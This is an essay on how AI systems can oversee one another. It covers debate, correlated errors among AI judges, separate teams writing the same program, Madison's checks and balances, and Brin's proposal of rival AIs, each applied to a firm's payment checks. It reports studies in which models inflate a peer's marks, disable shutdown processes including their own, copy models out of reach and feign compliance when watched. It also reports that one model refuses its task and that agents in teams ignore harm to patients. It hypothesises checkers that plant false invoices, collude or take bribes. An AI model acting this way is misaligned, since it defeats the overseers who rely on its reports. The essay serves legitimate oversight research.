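People may gain more from hearing AI models debate than weaker AI models do, even though people are less like the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A single adviser arguing for one answer did not help them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges had far less room to improve, so the comparison is not quite fair to them. The human judges were also still wrong 42% of the time after hearing both sides, which makes them poor checkers.

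The best form of help may depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. A weak judge may find an agreed chain of steps easier to follow than two clever arguments, but it is also least able to notice if the advisers have agreed on something false.

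Developers have tried these methods mostly in experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such an oversight protocol in production. Firms that deploy a weaker checker therefore have little evidence of how it would perform against a stronger system trying to deceive it over months of ordinary work.

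## Shared errors

The AI "CEO" of Anthropic's office shop approved the onion contract because it made the same mistake as the system it supervised. A third copy of the model would probably have approved it too. The value of a second checker depends on how often it catches errors the first one misses, which depends partly on its skill and partly on how much the two checkers' errors overlap.

### The false-agreement formula

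False agreement occurs when two checkers both accept something false, so neither raises an alarm. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give its rate as

FA = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> + *r* × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) × √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of false claims that each checker wrongly accepts. For the firm, a false claim is a bad payment that somebody presents as good. The correlation *r* is 0 when the checkers' misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The product *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> is the overlap chance alone would produce, and the rest of the formula is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

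Suppose the accounts system misses 10% of bad payments. The table shows how many get past both it and various treasury systems.

| Treasury system misses | Correlation *r* | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% |
| 15% | 0.1 | 2.6% |
| 15% | 0 | 1.5% |

If the treasury system misses 5% of bad payments, the rate of false agreement can vary tenfold even when neither system's own miss rate changes. It can't exceed 5%, because two systems can't both miss more than the better one misses alone. At 5%, the accounts system adds no protection, since it misses every bad payment that the treasury system misses. At a correlation of 0.3, the accounts system catches about half of those payments.

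The firm might try to reduce the overlap by buying a very different treasury system that misses 15%. If the correlation falls to 0.1, false agreement is 2.6%, so the firm has accepted a less accurate system for no benefit. The switch would help only if the correlation fell below about 0.09.

### Refusals and votes

The effect of shared errors also depends on how the firm combines its checkers' verdicts. Under the payment rule, any one system can refuse a payment, so adding a checker never lets more bad payments through, but it can stop more good ones. Checkers that make different errors therefore give more protection than checkers that share them, but also more false alarms. If three systems each wrongly refuse 4% of good payments and always err on the same ones, the firm has to review 40 wrongly refused payments for every 1,000 good ones. If their errors are independent, it has to review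 about 115.

A majority vote is riskier, because a group that shares a mistake can outvote a member that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of its legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

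### How far models' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. An approximation from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

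*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. Nine judges come to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1/*r*, which is about 2.6. The number describes how much information the panel provides, and does not mean that any two judges could replace all nine.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

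People disagree about many of these sentences, so a judge's "error" may be a reasonable minority opinion. Kohli therefore looked separately at 179 items on which at least 80% of the people agreed, and the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 independent judges. Panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, though this calculation treats the people as interchangeable.

Much larger collections of models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. In a set of 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. In a second set, of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the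 same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors might affect job applicants. Twenty firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants whom their AI model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, and even independent judges would tend to reject them. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has far fewer second chances than the number of firms suggests.

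The finding that better models err more alike comes partly from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which measures similarity with a score named CAPA:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their score is 0.5. Without this correction, any two good models would look alike because both are usually right. The score also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

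The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions raised the overlap only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

More recent models fit this trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

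Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this, because accurate judges would all appear wrong on the same questions. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong and each judge disagrees with the key 8% of the time. Even if the judges' real mistakes were independent, their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.43. The number of mistakes in the key is unknown, so 0.56 is best read as an upper estimate of how much these models' real errors overlap.

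### Judges' favour for similar models

Shared errors can look like favouritism. In *Great Models Think Alike*, nine models without an answer key marked 39 models' answers to exam questions. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since an accurate judge resembles other accurate models and should give them high marks. After *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The effect was generally larger for small judges. The paper acknowledges that this does not establish causation,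 because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to its judge without also making it less capable.

The explanation need not be a preference for similar models. As Kim and colleagues point out, a judge without an answer key can rely only on its own beliefs, so it passes a wrong answer it would have given itself and fails a right answer it does not know. They found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. This is another case of false agreement, and a firm could reduce it by supplying the missing facts. That remedy would not work on a checker that chose to protect the system it was checking.

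### Pairing models from different families

If similar models share errors, the natural remedy is to use a checker from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this remedy with 15 models from five families, all with weights that anyone can download. The largest had more than 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Each model separately judged the same claims, drawn from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and film reviews. The researchers then compared the verdicts of each pair of models.

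Each verdict came either from the model's own yes or no or from a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%, almost entirely because they made fewer errors. The part due to chance overlap fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percentage points, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7.

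By contrast, changing the family lowered the correlation but had little effect on false agreement. The researchers used two types of probe, which differ in how they separate true from false.

| Type of probe | Pair of models | Correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
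| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

This is because, under the formula, only about half of the false agreement comes from correlation. Lowering the correlation by this much therefore removes about one percentage point, and a small difference in accuracy can cancel that gain.

The comparison was slightly unfair to mixed pairs because two of the five families had only one model each, and those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixed pairs did no worse than same-family pairs with either type of probe, but the benefit was still at most about one point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm would learn much more by testing a particular pair on the kind of payment it handles than by checking who made the models.

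Using models from different families may matter more when one model checks another's work. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that neither model had written, but note that errors might overlap more on a model's own output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had models check one another's solutions and found that checkers often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. A checker from another family was often more useful than one from the same family or the model checking itself, and the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. The firm's accounts system would be checking another model's work in this way if it reads the purchasing system's explanation of each payment.

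Even a different kind of AI judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, and found correlated errors across the two. The results did not establish whether the cause was shared training, literal reading of the marking rules or disagreement among the human markers.

Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap much more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were much less accurate, answering correctly only 66% of the time. If a leading model is wrong 8% of the time and a small one 34%, then by the formula, two leading models with a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, while a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 3.6%.

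So a weaker checker can sometimes be worth having, if the strong ones share enough of their errors. But the mixed pair would disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with 6% for the two leading models, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement. A vote does not reliably settle them. On one dataset, the three leading models voting together were right 93.3% of the time, and a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, and the leading models 68.0%.

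### Contradictions that reveal shared errors

All these measurements require somebody to know the right answers, which a firm checking new payments usually doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues show that contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. For example, 61 must be either below 72 or above it, so a model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same error, and a checker can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

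Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten pairs, both models also accept the true claim, and the contradiction shows that they share an error. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its answers are wrong but consistent, so they look like those of a model that is right. The test therefore proves only that false agreement is at least 6%, when it is really 10%.

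The firm could ask its systems, in separate questions, whether a supplier delivered everything on the order and whether anything on the order is missing. If two systems both answered yes to both questions, the contradiction would expose a shared error. But if both had believed a forged delivery record, they would answer yes and then no, which is consistent, and the error would go unnoticed.

The proportion of shared errors that the test reveals varies widely. Models tend to answer yes, which makes contradictions more common. After correcting for this tendency, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% for probes. A checker trained to be consistent contradicts itself less often even if it is no more accurate, so the test reveals less about checkers that seem more reliable.

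Without an answer key, more data cannot show whether two models that agree are both right or both wrong. If the other claim in a pair were the true one, two models that had agreed on the truth would share an error while giving the same answers. A firm can still choose which agreed cases to review first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close either probe had been to rejecting them. Among the 10% with the narrowest margins, about 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. Reading two models together found shared errors no better than reading the better model alone.

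### Programs written separately

Software engineers met this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and engineers run the versions together and compare the results. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. This protects trains from a mistake in one program, but not from the same mistake in both.

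The case for the method assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

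Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher was not the cause.

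Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. That is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. They stress that they studied only one, fairly small program and that the result does not make the method useless.

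AI coding agents also make shared errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents running 23 models and asked each for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the trial cases. When these programs were run on a million test cases, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had made the same mistake. The specification asked about the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

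Voting still helped by removing mistakes that only one program made, but it left the mistakes that programs shared. On average, a single program failed 387 times, and a group of three deciding by majority failed 131 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting a few programs, including a very bad one that had failed 10,469 times by itself. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, close to the number of cases on which programs failed together.

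Using different models provides part of the benefit that independent failures would. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs from mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Changing the models' instructions made almost no difference. The single-model groups were still right more often, 94% of the time compared with 91%, presumably because the stronger models supplied more of them.

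These results partly conflict with the evidence from exam questions. Nogueira and colleagues found that weak models tended to fail together, while stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models. Perhaps weak models make the same elementary mistakes when they write code, while strong models taking exams get only the same few misleading questions wrong. Most of the models in the coding study were small or old, so it is weak evidence about the current leading models, but it does suggest that models don't inevitably become more similar as they become more skilled.

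### Giving checkers different evidence

Teams that work from the same specification share any errors or ambiguities in it. AI checkers that read the same file are in the same position, because another model can add judgement but no new information. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that judged 300 claims from identical packets of evidence. In one system, two models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and a third, the auditor, decided what each quotation established. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the system's verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's verdicts.

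Shared evidence makes errors overlap, even between systems from different developers. Suppose nine out of ten bad payments are crude, and a system that reads the firm's records misses 5% of them. The tenth comes with a well-forged delivery record, and the system misses 55% of those, so it misses 10% of bad payments overall. Suppose the firm buys two such systems from different developers, and their mistakes on any given type of payment are independent. Both systems will miss about 3.3% of bad payments, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all bad payments. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, which comes entirely from the forgeries and not from any similarity between the models.

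The firm could instead run a second copy of the first system and give it readings from the scales at the warehouse gate. If this copy misses 15% of bad payments, whether or not the delivery record is a good forgery, and its misses are unrelated to the first system's, only 1.5% of bad payments get past both. The firm is then better protected than it was with two developers, even though the second checker is less accurate than before and runs on the same model as the first. The copies would probably share some other errors, but the arrangement keeps its advantage as long as the correlation between their misses stays below about 0.16.

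The evidence used for a check has to come from a separate source. Scale readings don't protect against a forged delivery record if the clerk who forged it also enters the weights. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which one person wrote three specifications in three different languages, so any misunderstanding of the task could have passed into all of them. Another project had two specifications written independently and compared them mathematically, which exposed errors before anyone wrote a program.

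A checker must also rely on the evidence it receives. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages and left only unrelated ones, their systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have come from the models' training text, and models from different developers share much of that text.

Splitting up the evidence can hide frauds that a checker would find only by comparing documents. An invoice and the supplier's history may each look normal, but a checker who compares them will see that the firm already paid the same invoice in March. If one system sees only the invoice and the other only the history, both will approve it. The firm can avoid this by giving both systems the full file, plus a further source for each that the other does not have.

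## Shared values and rival motives

A checker with good judgement and fresh evidence still protects nobody unless its goals include stopping wrongdoing. The accounts system might detect that a supplier does not exist but approve the invoice anyway, because it gains from the payment or aims to keep the purchasing system out of trouble. People disagree about whether shared values would prevent this or cause it. Both sides can be right, because "shared values" can mean two things.

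### A common standard and a common stake

One AI system can check another only if the two agree on what counts as a violation. If a company's accounts system treats paying for goods before they arrive as normal and its treasury system treats it as fraud, the two will dispute honest payments until the finance director stops reading their reports.

A check is also weaker when both systems gain from the same outcome. If the firm scores both the purchasing system and the accounts system by how many orders go through each month, both benefit when a doubtful invoice passes, even if they agree on what fraud is. Rival football teams, by contrast, accept the same rules but want opposite results, so each is quick to point out the other's fouls.

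The story of the twins Anna and Betty suggests that two systems with the same goal share an interest only if success by either counts as success for both. If each system's goal is to control the most computing power itself, they are rivals.

The effect also depends on whether the values are good for people.

| | Values good for people | Values bad for people |
|---|---|---|
| Systems alike in values | Each wants to stop the other's wrongs, so honest mistakes are the main danger | Each approves the other's wrongs, so the check is worthless |
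| Systems unlike in values | They argue over priorities, such as low prices or accurate records, but both refuse a fraud | Each may expose the other when it gains by doing so, or they may strike a bargain at people's expense |

A designer rarely knows which column applies. Suppose any given model has a 10% chance of having bad values. If the accounts and treasury systems are copies of one model, there is a 10% chance that both have bad values. If their values are independent, that chance falls to 1%, but there is an 18% chance that exactly one system has bad values. A payment that needs both approvals is at risk only if both systems have bad values, so using different systems cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. But if either system could do serious harm by itself, for example by leaking the firm's bank details, using different systems raises the risk from 10% to 19%, because one system with bad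 values is enough. Variety in values therefore reduces the risk of harm that requires every system's cooperation, but increases the risk of harm that a single system can cause.

### Madison's design

In *The Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, Madison assumed that officials want power, a shared goal that makes them rivals. He tried to arrange the government so that each official could keep power only by defending the powers of the office.

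Madison began by arguing that each branch "should have a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this principle would require the people to choose every branch through separate channels. Madison allowed an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon frees them from any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. He also thought that if the legislature could cut a judge's salary, the judge would be independent only in name.

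An independent official may still see no reason to resist another branch's encroachment, so Madison wanted each branch to have both the constitutional means and the "personal motives" to do so. The veto gives presidents the means, and they have a motive to use it because they personally lose any powers of the office that Congress takes over.

The branches would not be equally strong, because the legislature predominates in a republic. Madison proposed dividing it into two houses and making them as little connected as their common work allowed, with "different modes of election, and different principles of action". At the time, voters would elect the House and state legislatures would choose the Senate. Two houses elected by the same people in the same way would be more likely to want the same things. Madison also considered giving the president an absolute veto, but feared that a president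 might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested that some connection between the president and the weaker house might work better, so that the house would support the president's rights without giving up its own.

Madison also worried that a majority of citizens would oppress a minority. A hereditary ruler could protect the minority but might side with the majority or turn on both. He preferred a large republic with so many interests that a majority could seldom unite around anything except justice and the general good. Such a republic protects a group partly because others may need its votes. People living among powerful AI systems would have similar protection only while some of the systems needed their support.

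A firm could copy much of this design by having separate teams choose the purchasing and accounts systems, and by denying the purchasing system access to the accounts system's settings and budget. Motives are harder to copy. Suppose the treasury system earns 10 points for each bad payment it stops and loses 1 for each good payment it refuses. It does best to refuse whenever it estimates the chance of a bad payment at more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. If that produces too many refusals, the firm can raise the penalty. Madison could assume that politicians were ambitious, but a firm can't assume that a system trained on points cares about stopping fraud. It might care about something else, or it might plant false invoices and then catch them to earn more points.

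### When one party holds both branches

American politicians turned out to be loyal to parties as well as to offices. According to NYU Law's summary of Levinson and Pildes's article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", one party has controlled both political branches more often than not since 1832. Courts do little to make up for the weaker checks that result. Judges usually uphold what a president does if Congress has authorised it or silently accepted it, so they check the president most effectively when an opposing party already holds part of the government. The article's remedies include giving the minority party in Congress some oversight tools, since that party has the motive to use them.

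Research on congressional investigations mostly supports this view, although early work contradicted it. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that major investigations of the executive were about as common when one party held both branches as when control was divided. *Divided We Quarrel* (2009), by David Parker and Matthew Dull, examined committee investigations of alleged fraud, waste and abuse in the executive branch from 1947 to 2004. It found that divided government produced more investigations, and more intensive ones, although the effect depended on the period and the parties involved. More investigations are not always better ones, because an opposing party also has a motive to find fault where there is none.

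The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised Levinson and Pildes's argument but thought it overstated in places. He pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who had tried, without notable success, to protect Congress's powers when his own party held the presidency. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues more broadly that conflict within parties also sustains the constitutional system. On this view, partisanship comes from rules and procedures rather than a fixed identity. The rules for choosing candidates and financing campaigns, for example, can lead members to work together or let them act independently.

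Elinson's point is a useful caution against assuming that AI models from one developer form a party and that models from different developers are opponents. Two copies of a model may have opposed stakes if a firm rewards one for low prices and the other for finding bad invoices, while models from competing developers may have a common stake if the firm rewards both for the number of payments they complete. A firm that wants its systems to check one another should look at their instructions, rewards and channels of communication as well as at who made them. How far instructions can divide copies of one model is an open question, since training may have given them common aims that instructions don't remove.

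### Rewards for exposing rivals

David Brin would deliberately build this kind of rivalry among AI systems, and he has no faith in teaching them ethics. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he argues that thousands of years of preaching may have improved ordinary people a little but never restrained the worst tyrants and predators. He says that giving many people the power to hold one another accountable partly worked. Brin (2026) still describes such reciprocal competition, like that among lawyers or scientists, as the only method that has ever tamed human predators.

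Brin's proposal, in the 2023 Wired essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, starts with identity. Every powerful AI system that seeks trust would keep a registered name and a physical home, with a core that stays in one particular piece of hardware even if most of the system's work happens elsewhere. Others could question the core to confirm who they were dealing with, much as police check a driving licence. The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose would provide a legal version of this identity.

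The identified systems would then compete for rewards, especially for exposing one another's misconduct. A system that stopped something bad might receive more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would have to list the offences in advance, and people would still help decide what counted as an offence. Brin expects the arrangement to keep working after human regulators have fallen behind, because "the watchers are made of the same stuff as the watched."

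Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, adds a more speculative reward. Systems that grew more capable and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, which would keep any single system from outgrowing the competition. The contest would need common rules. Brin agreed with a reader who wrote that competitive games need rules and referees, and said this was his point. He thinks markets, democracy, science, courts and sports all work because rules limit cheating.

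Brin's proposal calls for AI rivals that are "just as smart" as one another and relatively equal in strength. They must all have something to lose and recognise the same offences, and they should differ mainly in whose gain they seek. Brin also hopes, though he admits it sounds iffy, that AI rivals would want people as allies. People might be slow and dull by comparison, but they could still have resources that give one side the advantage, and one AI system could warn them about another's tricks.

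### Objections to Brin's proposal

Brin (2026), in *AIlien Minds*, argues against isolating powerful systems because isolation rewards escape. If only a few systems get out, they will be the ancestors of all that follow. He therefore wants to give systems positive reasons to become individuals. But one reader of these updates doubts that software can be an individual. A person runs on one body, the reader writes, and if an AI system has no machine of its own, solutions that depend on individuals may fail. Brin intends his hardware core to serve as that body, though losing it might not matter to a system with working copies elsewhere.

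Identities can also be forged. Brin considers recording them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, but notes that its security depends on theories that smarter systems might overturn. This is one reason he prefers to tie identity to hardware.

A wrongdoer might pay its rivals to keep quiet. Suppose a fraud is worth 100 to the purchasing system and the reward for exposing it is 30. If one rival notices, the purchasing system can pay it slightly more than 30 and keep nearly 70. If four rivals notice, it would have to pay them more than 120 in total, so the fraud is not worth attempting. More rivals help, as long as they notice the fraud independently and don't bargain as a group.

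Rewards also give systems a reason to stage offences. If exposing a minor offence earns 30 and the offender loses only 20, two systems can take turns offending and reporting, and share a profit of 10 each time. To prevent this, the penalty has to be larger than the reward. But a large penalty makes a false accusation more harmful to a rival, so somebody must decide which accusations are true. People may judge poorly even after hearing both sides, as they did in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran. Leaving offences undefined would make judging harder, because the judge would also have to decide whether what happened was wrong.

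Brin admits that some system will try to take over or flood the world with its offspring. He replies that cheating is a law of nature, that higher minds will see the benefits of fair competition, and that "there comes a point when you must trust your children." This is a large concession, because the main attraction of the proposal was that it did not depend on AI systems being good. Brin can say that he is appealing to their interests, since fair competition has made societies richer and more inventive than tyranny has. That may persuade a system that expects to remain one of many, but a system that expects to win outright has much less reason to care.

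### Models that protect other models

Brin's rewards might have to overcome an opposing tendency. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports tests of eight models from six developers in which a model acted to save another from shutdown without being asked. According to Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the tests were set in a fictional AI company. One model had to assess another model's work or manage the files containing that model, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The first model learned about its past dealings with the other from material it read during the task.

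All eight models showed some protective behaviour. They inflated the other model's marks, disabled the shutdown process, copied the other model elsewhere, or pretended to comply when they expected people to be watching. Rates varied widely by model and behaviour. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate. Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials it disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Models protected even those they recognised as uncooperative, though less often. The presence of another model also affected how they treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown process 31% of the time with a peer present and 1% of the time without one.

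Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal is a nuisance for a firm, but it is less serious than a secretly inflated mark, which defeats the purpose of having a checker.

The researchers raised the possibility that "something resembling AI solidarity" explains this behavior, along with a general aversion to harming other agents, as Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) collects several reasons to doubt that the models act out of loyalty. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that models learn from human writing and that people tend to protect one another, so the models may be imitating a human pattern. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks the study treats models too much like people and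 that the safer conclusion is that "models are just doing weird things". Other critics suspect that the models detected they were being tested. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome without implying a motive.

Kahn describes Google DeepMind research which found that models' efforts to save themselves in earlier studies came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, says that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also saw Gemini 3.1 Pro copy other models while running in ordinary software that companies use to build agents, which makes it less likely that the artificial setting fully explains the behaviour.

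If models were loyal to AI systems in particular, they should do less for a human in the same position. Researchers who repeated part of the experiment with an employee facing dismissal found no significant difference between the human and AI cases across the four models they tested, which suggests that the models are lenient in general. This is somewhat reassuring for people who fear that AI systems will ally with each other, but the finance director gets a false report whether the motive is loyalty or leniency.

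Whatever the cause, this threatens punishment more than blocking. Nothing happens to the purchasing system when the accounts system refuses an invoice, but it may be suspended if the accounts system reports it to the finance director, and that is the situation in which these models bent the rules. A firm could therefore ask its checkers to judge individual payments and have someone else decide what happens to the system that proposed them. It could also avoid pairing the same two systems for long, since the models were most protective of models with a good record of cooperation. For a similar reason, Madison wanted the two houses of the legislature to have as little connection with each other as possible.

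### When every agent leaves safety to the others

Systems can also fail to check one another without protecting anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same Claude model. All the agents were cooperative and shared a goal, so if the model's values are good, these teams belong in the top left of the table above.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to decide which to give up. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging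 everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams of a manager and eight programmers wrote programs that caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than those of a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So it is hard to predict how a team of copies will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team behaves on a different task.

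Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, and when they found that it endangered patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, these behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model.

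Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for dangers in the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the average score by 26 points over the ordinary team. Combining the lead with a written statement of the safety requirements raised it by 32 points. In a separate task, writing proposals for consulting clients, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored better on ethics than a single agent once they had an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command.

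The safety lead was another copy of the same model. It shared the cognition and values of the agents it watched and had no rival stake, so neither difference nor rivalry was necessary here. Instead, it had a job that nobody else could be expected to do and the authority to do it. This result applies to agents that would have prevented the harm on their own. If the model had been willing to let patients die to save money, a safety lead built on it would probably have been willing too. The researchers also treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, which can be disputed. And they tested only Claude models, so teams that mix models from different developers might behave differently.

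### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Agents with rival stakes can produce worse results even when none of them is dishonest. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of users with a team in which each user had an agent. The users' requests competed for something scarce, such as computing time, clinic appointments or places in a queue of software changes waiting for release. Teams did worse overall than the single agent in all four settings, though not for every model and version of the task.

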